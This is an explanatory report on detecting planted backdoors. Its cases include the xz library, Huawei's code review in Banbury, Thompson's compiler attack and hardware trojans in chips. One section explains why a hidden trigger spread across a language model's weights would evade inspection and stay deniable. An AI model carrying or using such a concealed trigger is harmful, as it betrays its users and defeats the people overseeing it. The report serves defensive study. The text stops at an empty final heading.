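# Detecting planted malicious functionality in foreign-origin AI systems and hardware

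## What counts as planted functionality, and where in an AI system could it sit?

Governments, hospitals and companies buy AI models, chips and network equipment from foreign makers. Some of these buyers suspect that a maker, or the state behind it, has secretly added a harmful function. Security engineers have investigated such suspicions for decades by extracting software from devices, reading source code, photographing circuits and watching network traffic. AI models are harder to examine this way because what a model does depends mostly on billions of numbers set by training and very little on code written by people.

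Planted code and an accidental mistake can give an outsider similar access to a system, as two cases from 2024 show. Both involve the OpenSSH server, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. In March a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins on a development version of Debian Linux were using a lot of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) traced the delay to xz, a compression library that the server loads indirectly on several Linux distributions. Hidden code in xz redirected one step of the login check to itself, probably so that an outsider could run commands without a valid login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library* reports that a maintainer of the library put the code there. In July *regreSSHion*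 (2024), from the security company Qualys, described a flaw in the server itself. A stranger who connected and let the login time run out could, with lucky timing, run any command with full administrator rights. The flaw arose because a rewrite of the logging code in October 2020 accidentally removed a line that guarded against a flaw reported in 2006.

The owner of a hijacked machine could not tell these two apart by what happened to it, but they differ in how the code got there. Part of the xz code existed only in the release archives and not in the public repository, the rest sat in the repository disguised as test files, and the whole stayed quiet in the presence of some debugging tools. All of that would be very hard to do by accident. Miller (2025), the OpenSSH developer who made the 2020 change, wrote in *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem*, a year after the discovery, that two lines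 got lost in a merge of about 500 and that nobody reviewed that step again. He added that the bug would make a poor backdoor. Qualys needed about 10,000 tries and six to eight hours to break into a current 32-bit system, and anyone could use the hole. The xz code worked reliably and, in Miller's view, only for the people who had planted it.

Malmgren (2025), in *Followup on Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem*, still held that "we cannot rule out malicious intent", citing renamed functions and an unusually large edit. That is correct, but it is correct of almost any serious bug, and an ordinary rewrite would leave the same traces. Miller's argument from clumsiness is also incomplete, because a saboteur might accept a clumsy tool to have an excuse ready.

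### The terms

Planted functionality is a function that someone deliberately put into a product and hid from the buyer, and that works against the buyer's interest. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. A backdoor is planted functionality that stays inactive until a trigger activates it. The trigger is a chosen input or condition, such as a password, a date, or a phrase in a prompt. An app that secretly copies its user's contacts every time it starts contains planted functionality but no backdoor, because it has no trigger. A bug that a developer deliberately leaves in is both planted functionality and a vulnerability.

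Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, observed that the computing community had never agreed on a technical definition of a backdoor, and proposed that a mechanism must meet all three tests of intent, consent and access to count as one. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) documented 50 flaws in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* explains that their classification covers a common borderline case, flaws that follow directly from a deliberate design feature although nobody meant harm. A manufacturer would want to use this category for a maintenance login that the factory forgot to remove.

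Thomas and Francillon give the most exact account in *Backdoors*. They break a backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload (the code the trigger sets off) and the privileged state the attacker finally reaches. In one of their examples, a D-Link router's settings page skipped the password for any browser that identified itself with a string containing "joel backdoor" spelled in reverse. The path from trigger to payload is explicit in the code here, and they count every such case as intentional. When the path runs through an apparent bug, they call it a deniable backdoor if circumstances suggest intent and an accidental vulnerability if nothing does, but they concede that the two can't be distinguished on technical grounds alone. All eleven real backdoors in their main comparison were explicit, but the sample includes only backdoors that somebody found, and explicit ones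 are the easiest to find.

### Presence, intent and future control

Public arguments about foreign technology tend to mix up three questions: whether a harmful function is present, whether someone intended it, and whether the supplier could add one later. The answers can differ widely, as they do for one Chinese patient monitor.

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. In *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that all three versions it examined of the monitor's firmware, or built-in software, contained a routine that connects to a fixed internet address, copies whatever files it finds there over the device's own programs, and runs them. The address belonged to a university, not Contec. CISA thought the routine was very unlikely to be an update feature,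 because it neither verified the files nor recorded which versions it had installed. The monitor also sent patient data to the same address when it started up.

The security company Claroty took a monitor apart and found the same routine. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* nevertheless concludes that it was most likely bad design. Contec printed the address in its manuals and told hospitals to assign it to a central server on their own network. On this reading, the engineers should have picked a private address instead of a public one, and the data leaks only if a hospital doesn't follow the instructions.

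There is no dispute that the connection exists. Claroty has the better evidence on intent, since a maker who wants to hide a connection does not usually print it in the manual, though a manual cannot prove good faith. Official labels do not help much here. Claroty's *CVE-2025-1204* lists a related Contec flaw, which Claroty itself reported, under the category "hidden functionality".

Whatever Contec intended, anyone who controls the address, or can impersonate it, may be able to put new software on the device. Claroty found no file server there when it looked, but warned that someone could set one up later. In a 2022 demonstration, its researchers impersonated the address and took over a monitor.

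The same holds for any product that accepts updates, because the version an inspector clears can later be replaced. The supplier might replace it by choice or on its government's orders, or an intruder in the supplier's systems might do so. Inspection can show whether an update channel exists and who can use it, but not what the supplier will do under pressure, which depends on law and politics. A government can therefore bar a supplier such as the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek without having found anything in its models, and a clean inspection of Huawei's equipment would not by itself settle concerns about the next update.

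### The layers of an AI system

A planted function can sit at any level of a system. The levels differ greatly in what an inspector can read, and also in whether there is a reference copy, meaning a design, chip, program or model known to be clean that the inspector can compare with the suspect one.

The lowest layer is the chip, where a malicious change to the circuit is called a hardware trojan. An inspector can measure the chip's timing and power use, or strip it down and photograph the wiring, which destroys the chip. A company that sends its own design to a foreign factory can use its design files as a reference, but a buyer of finished AI processors usually has no reference.

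Firmware is easier to inspect. Claroty unsoldered the monitor's memory chip, read out its contents, recovered an ordinary Linux file system and found the main program in it. Software tools can turn such machine code into something a specialist can follow without the maker's source code. Inspection often finds something suspicious. *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices* (Thomas, 2018) describes backdoor-like constructs as pervasive in this kind of firmware. The main difficulty is getting a clean copy for comparison. Inspectors can compare successive versions to see what changed, but the versions all come from the maker. CISA had three, and the routine was in every one, so none could serve as a clean copy.

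The operating system and its libraries sit above the firmware. Much of this software is open source, so an inspector can read its source code and use the public repository as a rough reference copy. In the xz case, however, the line that triggered the attack was missing from the repository and present only in the archives from which distributions built their packages, so a reader of the repository would not have seen it. Inspectors therefore need binary equivalence, which is proof that the program running on a device was built from the source code they read. Even that would not have exposed the larger part of the malicious xz code, which was in the repository, disguised as test data.

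Planted functionality could also sit in the app through which people use a model, or in the files that accompany the model (the code that loads it, the settings, and the table that converts text into numbers). An inspector can take an app apart and record what it sends over the network. Loading code is often public and short enough to read, and inspectors can compare it with standard open-source versions. If the model runs on the supplier's own servers, outsiders can't read anything stored there or verify that the model stays the same from day to day.

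The last layer is the weights.

### Why reading weights is different

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit takes some numbers in, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The output *y* goes on to further units. In a language model, the first inputs represent pieces of text, and the final outputs give a probability for each possible next piece. The weights *w* and the constants *b* (usually counted among the weights) start out more or less random. Training, not a person, then sets each value by running the network on a huge number of examples and adjusting every weight slightly each time, in whichever direction reduces the error.

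An open-weight model is one whose developer releases its weights for anyone to download and run. An inspector has all of the model's weights but lacks a way to interpret them. An ordinary program with a secret password must somewhere compare input against it, and tools exist that search machine code for fixed values that unlock otherwise unreachable functions. A network that has learned to misbehave on a secret phrase need not contain the phrase or a branch that tests for it. The behaviour can be spread across many weights that also help answer harmless questions.

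This undermines the criterion that worked for the D-Link router. Thomas and Francillon infer intent from an explicit path between trigger and payload. A neural network processes all inputs with the same kind of arithmetic, and a planted response has no special form that distinguishes it from one the network learned by chance from its training data. In their terms, nearly every backdoor in weights would be deniable.

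There are almost no clean reference copies at this layer either. A checksum can prove that a downloaded file is the one the developer published, but not that the published file was clean. Training a second model for comparison does not solve the problem, because two runs on the same data from different random starting points produce different weights even without tampering. If a supplier has adapted somebody else's public model, an inspector can compare the two and see which weights changed, but that comparison alone does not show what the changes do.

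### Testing from outside and from inside

A black-box tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. For an AI model, that means sending prompts and studying replies, which is all an outsider can do with a model on the supplier's servers. A white-box tester can also read the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing a reply.

The patient monitor shows what black-box testing and code review are each good for. In a black-box test, CISA set up a simulated network, invented a patient, attached the sensors and watched the data leak out. The test worked because the leak occurred at every start. Claroty could trigger the routine that overwrites the device's programs only by pressing a particular button while the monitor was booting. A tester who did not press it would have seen nothing, and both teams understood the routine by reading the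 code. The xz attack was even harder to observe from outside. When Freund set the conditions it expected, a trivial command to the server took about half a second. When one ordinary terminal session setting was left in place, the same command took a hundredth of a second and nothing looked wrong.

Edsger Dijkstra made the general argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 million billion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore try only a tiny fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

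*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to Dijkstra's remark, which he knew about. If a program has few enough possible inputs, testers can try them all. Language models have far too many inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ different prompts of ten pieces, and real prompts run to thousands of pieces. Dijkstra was also worried about accidental bugs, whereas someone who plants a trigger can choose one that testers are unlikely to try.

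Dijkstra concluded that assurance requires reasoning from a mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box, so programmers must build programs with a structure that people can reason about. Training does not build neural networks that way. The remaining question is whether any amount of testing, with or without access to the weights, can show that a network has no hidden trigger.

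## How have governments examined foreign equipment and its source code?

Source code is the easiest part of a foreign product to inspect, provided the supplier agrees to show it. In 2010, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers with British security clearance read the code of the equipment the company sold to British phone and broadband operators. The published reports on HCSEC are probably the most detailed public account of a government examining a foreign supplier's code.

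### Who ran the centre

Huawei owned and funded the centre, an obvious weakness in an inspection, so the British government added several checks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed the work. After a 2012 review by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, the National Security Adviser recommended a supervisory board, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*. This Oversight Board began work in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members were officials and people from the operators. Under the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement and led the selection of the centre's senior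 staff.

HCSEC staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) counted 38 staff at the end of 2018. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance was granted, typically after six months, and one recruit failed the vetting and had to leave. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre's money, hiring or reports. Their audit for 2018 raised no major concerns. Ernst & Young did not judge the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed.

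### From source code to running program

The NCSC, the operators and the centre chose which Huawei products to examine by ranking them by risk. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least every two years. In 2018 the centre completed 39 examinations of single products and three of operators' installations that combined several products. When a member of Parliament asked about 5G equipment that the centre examined only after deployment, the Cabinet Office replied that the operators' rollout determined the schedule. It would not list what the centre had examined because that information was commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament.

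Huawei then had 30 days to hand over source code and 12 weeks to supply hardware. The code stayed in a building that both the British government and Huawei's headquarters had approved. The centre also replicated the operators' networks there to test equipment under realistic conditions.

Network equipment contains far more code than a few dozen people can read line by line. Reviewers therefore use static analysis tools, which scan a program without running it and flag risky patterns, and then read the most exposed parts themselves. The tools can be fooled, as the HCSEC Oversight Board showed in 2019 with a Huawei product for 4G base stations. Many security holes arise when a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Huawei's own rules required safer copying functions, which also take the size of the block and refuse to exceed it. The reviewers found lines in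 the source that told the compiler to swap a function with "SAFE" in its name for the ordinary unsafe one and drop the size limit, so the calls looked safe wherever they appeared in the source.

The reviewers also examined the finished program on a circuit board that handles outside traffic. They counted over 600 direct calls to unsafe memory-copying functions, about 11 percent of all direct calls to memory-copying functions. For functions that copy text, the unsafe share was about 22 percent. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

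The centre still had to check whether the source code matched the software on the equipment. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine code that the device runs. To establish binary equivalence, the centre tried to build binaries from Huawei's source code and compare them with the ones Huawei had released.

Two builds of the same source often differ even when nobody has tampered with either. Some compilers write the date or a folder name into the binary, and some arrange the code differently from one run to the next. Inspectors must then trace every difference to a harmless cause, because an unexplained one could contain a planted function. A reproducible build avoids this problem by fixing the source, tools and settings so exactly that anyone who repeats the build gets the same bytes. The Board set a slightly lower standard, asking that the two binaries be equivalent but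 not necessarily identical.

At first, Huawei could not do even that. The programme started with four pilot products, but by the end of 2018 the Board could report a successful repeatable build for only one, a broadband product. No British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks couldn't accommodate. The centre was still checking the other products or had not started on them.

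The centre traced the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. Machines that should have been clean at the start of each build still held material from earlier builds. Some compilers were long out of support and did not give the same output every time. Components with the same version number had significantly different contents. British officials had demanded better control of code and tools in 2010, and in 2016 Huawei had rejected a report in which the centre described many of the same problems. The centre and the NCSC eventually agreed that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch, because trying to match binaries one product at a time was not working. In the meantime, nobody could be confident that the programs running in British networks had been built from the source code in Banbury.

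### What the inspectors found

In 2018, the HCSEC Oversight Board lowered its assessment, writing in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the national security risks from Huawei's equipment. It repeated that assessment in 2019 and added that Huawei had made no material progress.

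During 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. These included default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in publicly accessible parts of the software. Some serious flaws the centre had reported in earlier versions remained in newer ones.

The clearest numbers are for OpenSSL, an open-source library that many products use to encrypt network traffic. A product should contain a single, current copy of such a library, so that a fix reaches every part that uses it. The HCSEC Oversight Board compared two major versions of Huawei's 4G base station software, the later of which was meant to include all of the company's improvements.

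| OpenSSL code in the product | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 OpenSSL versions | 6, from 2 OpenSSL versions |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 OpenSSL versions | 17, from 3 OpenSSL versions |
| Small fragments | from 10 OpenSSL versions | from the same 10 |

This was a large improvement, but it did not make the product safe. The later version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

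John Gilmore, a veteran American programmer and digital rights activist, called the problems the centre found typical and industry-wide in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (2020). The reports can't settle whether he was right, because Huawei was the only supplier with which the NCSC had agreed such an arrangement by 2020. The Board did judge that Huawei fell short of good industry practice, but it published no counts for a competitor's base station.

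### Did the defects point to the Chinese state?

The HCSEC Oversight Board recorded in 2019 that the NCSC "does not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference". It put them down to poor engineering and noted that a range of attackers could exploit them.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went much further, responding that the report had confirmed that Huawei's equipment has no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The Board had not written this. The NCSC's statement was about the defects that the centre had found, so it did not rule out an undiscovered backdoor. The centre also couldn't yet show that the source code it had read matched the programs in use.

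Still, the reports are evidence in Huawei's favour. The 2019 report does not describe a planted function, although security-cleared engineers had been examining Huawei's products for eight years, with access to the source code and good reason to report one. The Board agreed that the report needed no confidential annex and said that the published text was its full analysis. If the government had found a backdoor and kept it quiet, that statement would be false.

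The number of flaws makes it harder to tell whether any were deliberate. If someone at Huawei had wanted to plant a way in, they could easily have hidden an ordinary-looking memory error among several hundred others, and a reviewer who found it would probably have recorded it as another bug. Intent matters less to the operators than it may seem, because they can repair a deliberate flaw as effectively as an accidental one without proving who put it there.

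### What became of the centre

The Board left its verdict unchanged in 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. *The UK’s New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes the decision mainly to American sanctions on Huawei's supplies and much less to any reassessment of technical security. The NCSC worried that the sanctions would stop it from giving enough assurance about some products. In October 2022 ministers made the removal legally binding by issuing orders to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

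The sanctions also affected the centre, because the United States had put Huawei's British company on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed organisations. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC therefore moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei's parent company still owned indirectly.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2021 report seems to be its last, and it contains the best news on binary equivalence. In 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds whose source the centre could easily link to the equipment in use, with any differences easily explained. Huawei promised the same for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The Board still saw no overall improvement in software quality that year, which a build check does not measure because it only confirms where a program came from.

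City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* and Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* repeat a Daily Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible, decided to stop publication. Work was still continuing in Banbury then. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later said the committee's examinations had ended and "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced them. The centre's company may have outlived the committee. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, an entry on a company-data website, lists it as active six years after its founding in January 2020, but this doesn't prove that anyone is still examining equipment.

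Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Huawei kept its promise on binary equivalence. Future decisions about suppliers may be even harder to check, because ministers proposed in August 2026 a power to ban a supplier from critical sectors such as energy and health without naming it publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*).

### Thompson's compiler

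A successful build check still leaves the compiler unexamined. If inspectors use the supplier's compiler, and it secretly adds code to the programs it translates, their build and the supplier's will both contain the added code and will match.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme version of this in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler for the C programming language so that whenever it recognised the source code of the Unix login program, it added code that let him log in as any user with a particular password he knew.

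Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so Thompson made another. Programmers write C compilers in C and use the existing compiler to build the next version. When Thompson's compiler recognised the C compiler's source code, it inserted both changes into the new compiler. He could then delete the changes from the source, and anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler. The login program still accepted the password, although the source of both programs was clean.

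Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people who rely on programs they did not write themselves. He added that he could have hidden the trick in other tools that handle programs, or even in a processor's microcode.

### Wheeler's reply

David A. Wheeler, an American software security researcher, published a practical test for this attack in 2005 and gave a formal proof of it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The test needs a second compiler from a different origin. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its published source code *s*, and the second compiler *T*. Let *compile*(*s*, *X*) be the binary that results when compiler *X* translates *s*. The inspector then does the following:

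1. Compile *s* with *A* and check that the result is *A* again, byte for byte. This shows that the build is repeatable.
2. Compile *s* with the second compiler: *B*₁ = *compile*(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* again with the result: *B*₂ = *compile*(*s*, *B*₁).
4. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, byte for byte.

*B*₁ will not look like *A*, because *T* produces machine code in its own style. But if *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, both programs are translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input. The opening step confirmed that *A* turns *s* into *A*, so *B*₁ must do the same, and its output, *B*₂, equals *A*.

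Thompson's compiler would pass the opening step because it reproduces its own hidden changes, but it would fail the final comparison. *T* does not recognise *s* and inserts nothing, so *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both clean, while *A* contains extra code that *B*₂ lacks.

The test assumes that *T* does not react to *s* with the same hidden changes. *T* can be slow or outdated, and it can even contain another backdoor, as long as that backdoor does not affect this job. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way. An inspector can make that harder by choosing *T* late or by repeating the test with several compilers. The computer running the test must also be trustworthy. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used C compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler containing a deliberate Thompson-style attack, which the test exposed.

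A mismatch does not prove sabotage, because a compiler whose output varies will also produce one. Some of the tools the centre found at Huawei in 2018 had this defect. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

### The xz backdoor and the limits of open review

Reading the source code also failed to expose the login backdoor in the compression library xz, although the code was open to everyone. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to the project in 2021 and, over about two years, gained enough trust to publish new releases. The releases of February and March 2024 contained the backdoor. The small part found only in the release archives was a line in a build script. When someone built the library as a package for certain Linux systems, this line unpacked another script from one of the fake test files,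 and that script added precompiled code from another test file to the library.

Neither a reproducible build nor an honest compiler would have exposed the xz backdoor, because anyone who built xz twice from the release archive would have got the same infected library both times. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the extra line. But differences between the two were normal, because release archives of this kind routinely include automatically generated build scripts that are missing from the repository. The centre in Banbury had the same difficulty with Huawei's binaries, where harmless differences could hide a harmful one.

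Freund, the Microsoft engineer who noticed the slow logins, was measuring the performance of a database, not reviewing xz. He also remembered odd error messages from a memory-checking tool some weeks earlier. Once he had a reason to look, he could work out how the code got in from the public archive and the test files. He found the backdoor about five weeks after the first infected release, before it had reached most of the stable Linux distributions. This was partly luck, because a more efficient backdoor might not have caused a noticeable delay.

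### What source review can establish

The value of a clean review depends on what the attacker is suspected of doing. If a competent team reads all the login code and finds no secret password written openly into it, as there was in the D-Link router, that is good evidence that there isn't one. The same team would have much weaker evidence that a base station contains no deliberate memory error, because it will not find every memory error and can't tell a deliberate one from an accidental one by reading the code. The xz case suggests that reviewers should also treat test files, build scripts and anything else that enters the build as code, even when it looks like data.

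The result also applies only to what the team examined. The NCSC would not assume that its findings about one Huawei product were true of others, because Huawei's teams worked in different ways. A new software version needs a new build check and at least a review of the changes. Source review can still be useful to a buyer. In 2020 Huawei repaired every vulnerability the centre reported, including critical ones in its broadband equipment, where it rewrote some of the code.

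Neural networks lack even this imperfect chain of checks. The chain is useful for ordinary software, but it doesn't cover the processor. Even a binary with no malicious code runs on a chip that somebody else designed or manufactured.

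## Can a malicious circuit be found in a finished chip?

Inspectors can find many malicious changes in a finished chip if they have its design file and are able to destroy the chip. Buyers of foreign AI processors usually lack that file, and it would not help them much if they suspect the designer.

### Where a trojan could enter

Engineers describe a chip in code. Design software converts the code into standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation or store a bit, and produces a layout file with the position of every cell and wire. A chip factory, or foundry, uses this file to make masks, the stencils used to project the circuit onto silicon. Other companies may then package the chips, mount them on circuit boards and ship them.

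A hardware trojan could enter at any of these steps. During design, it could come from a dishonest employee, corrupted design software or a block of circuitry bought from another company. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that an attacker could also alter the layout file on its way to the foundry, and that a single foundry employee with access to the files could do the same. After manufacture, someone could swap the chip for another or add a component to the board.

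A designer can look for a trojan added at the foundry by comparing the chip with the clean design file. This comparison won't reveal a trojan the designer put in, because the file contains it too. The imaging research below deals with dishonest foundries. China's suspicion of the American company Nvidia concerns a possible trojan from the designer, because Nvidia designs its processors and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

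### Why tests rarely activate a trojan

Factories test chips by applying inputs and checking the outputs. Engineers derive these tests from the chip's design to catch manufacturing faults, such as a wire that always carries a 0. A trojan added later is not in the design, so none of these tests is designed to catch it.

An attacker could add a circuit that monitors 64 internal signals and acts only when they match one particular pattern of zeros and ones. There are 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a tester who could produce a billion different patterns a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The attacker needs only a hundred or so simple logic gates to recognise the pattern, a tiny addition to a chip with a million cells. Testing is even harder than this calculation suggests, because testers control the chip's inputs and may not know how to produce a given pattern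 on its internal wires.

A trigger can also occur too often for the attacker's purposes. Suppose a trojan activates when four signals are all 1 at the same time, and each signal is independently 1 in one clock cycle out of 1,000. All four would coincide once every 10¹² cycles on average. On a chip running at a billion cycles a second, that is about once every 17 minutes, so the trojan would soon go off by accident.

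Test engineers can choose inputs that push rarely used signals to their unusual values, which makes moderately rare triggers easier to hit. But attackers can adapt too. *ATTRITION* (2022) used reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and reward, to attack trojan detection methods. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine functional testing because it is cheap, but they warn that no realistic amount of testing will catch a sufficiently rare trigger.

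### Comparing power use and timing

A dormant trojan still draws a little current and slightly slows the wires it taps. Inspectors can look for these effects by running the same program on a suspect chip and a reference chip and comparing their power use or signal delays. This method doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it doesn't damage either chip.

The measured power of a suspect chip is roughly

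*P* = *P*(design) + *P*(manufacturing variation) + *P*(measurement noise) + *P*(trojan)

Inspectors can average out measurement noise by repeating the measurement, but this doesn't remove the manufacturing variation between chips. A trojan of a hundred cells adds 0.01 percent to a chip with a million cells, whereas trojan-free chips of the same model can differ in power use by several percent. Inspectors can make a trojan easier to detect by running programs that keep most of the chip idle, so that a trojan in the active part accounts for more of the signal.

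In IC fingerprinting, inspectors measure a few randomly chosen chips, take them apart to confirm that they are clean, and then use the recorded measurements as a reference for checking the rest. They need to look inside at least one chip because, if the foundry altered the masks, every chip contains the trojan and comparing the chips with one another will not reveal it.

### Photographing the circuit

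*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspectors can find changes to a chip by photographing it and comparing the images with its layout file. The study used four real chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos, as the red team, altered the layout files. He made ten changes per chip at random positions. In four places, the chip then appeared to have a logic cell where the design had only filler, and in six it appeared to have a different logic cell from the one in the design. The blue team had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

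The blue team milled each chip from the back and etched away the remaining silicon to expose the underside of the lowest layer, where the cells are. A scanning electron microscope took thousands of images, which software joined together and lined up with the layout file. To find added cells, a program searched the filler areas for vias, the small metal contacts that logic cells have and filler cells lack. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of the type named in the file.

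| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Ruhr University Bochum's press release about the study, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, reports about 500 false alarms and "more than 1.5 million" examined cells. The totals may differ because the larger one includes filler cells. Either way, the false alarm rate is low enough for a person to check every flagged cell. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and the team expected a clean room and a better microscope to help.

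The three misses were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where the inspectors found only half of the replaced cells. A trojan that needs many replacements would be easier to catch, because an inspector has to notice only one of them. If each replacement had an independent 50% chance of detection, a trojan made of ten would escape about once in 1,000 inspections. But the red team chose cells at random, which a real attacker would not do.

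Large chips would also take a long time to photograph. The team photographed between one and two square millimetres per chip, while Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H20 processor that China complained about, covers about 814 square millimetres. At the pace the team managed on the 28-nanometre chip, a single microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100. A well-funded laboratory could use several faster microscopes, but the H100's features are also much smaller, so the images would have to be sharper.

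### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to test whether better microscopes would solve the problem. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples into a clean map of its vias. They then compared the maps of cells with the same width but different functions.

Their method found all 24 replaced cells on the four chips, including the three the original team had missed. It raised only 91 false alarms on the 28-nanometre chip but more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, where the software misclassified bright spots as vias.

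They also found pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns: five pairs at 28 nanometres, one each at 40 and 90, and none at 65. Most pairs were logical opposites. At 28 nanometres, for example, some inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, had the same pattern as buffers, which pass their input on unchanged. Better images of the vias would not distinguish the cells in these pairs.

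To show what an attacker could do with such a pair, Dorschel and colleagues designed a version of Ibex, a small open-source processor, in which two swaps between inverters and buffers disabled a security check. Any program could then read memory reserved for the operating system. The swaps required no new wiring. Because the trojan had no trigger, any program that tried to read protected memory would expose it. Adding a trigger would require changing many more cells. The researchers did not manufacture the chip or measure its power use, but they expected swaps this small to be very hard to detect with electrical tests.

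The designer can prevent this attack with little increase in chip size or power use. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types involved from their 28-nanometre design, the chip grew by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A buyer of finished chips can't choose which cell types the design uses. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, although they had only one 28-nanometre chip and none with smaller features.

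Other trojans are even harder to find by inspection. A dopant-level trojan changes the small quantities of added elements that make a transistor work, without changing the shapes of the cells or wires. Researchers showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal these changes too, but Dorschel and colleagues consider it costly and difficult to get even results across a whole chip. An analog trojan can build up electric charge in a tiny component until there is enough to flip a bit. A check of the digital logic alone would miss it, so an inspector has to work out what every added structure does electrically.

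### What a destroyed chip says about the others

Milling and etching destroy the chip, so an inspected chip cannot be used. The result applies to other chips only if they are identical to it.

The chips left unexamined are often identical to those inspected, because a foundry prints many chips from one set of masks and an alteration to a mask appears in all of them. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against a change in the masks, at least of the kinds that the imaging can detect. It is poor evidence against tampering with a few units, such as swapping chips in a shipment to one ministry. If one chip in 100 is altered, an inspector who picks 20 at random for destructive imaging has an 82 percent chance of seeing only clean ones.

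Methods that leave the chip intact could in theory check every unit. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray imaging at sufficient resolution has so far required a synchrotron (a type of particle accelerator), and infrared imaging shows less detail. An inspector can still use cheaper images to check that the chips in a shipment have the same overall layout as the one in the laboratory, which would catch a crude swap.

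### Supermicro and the solar inverters

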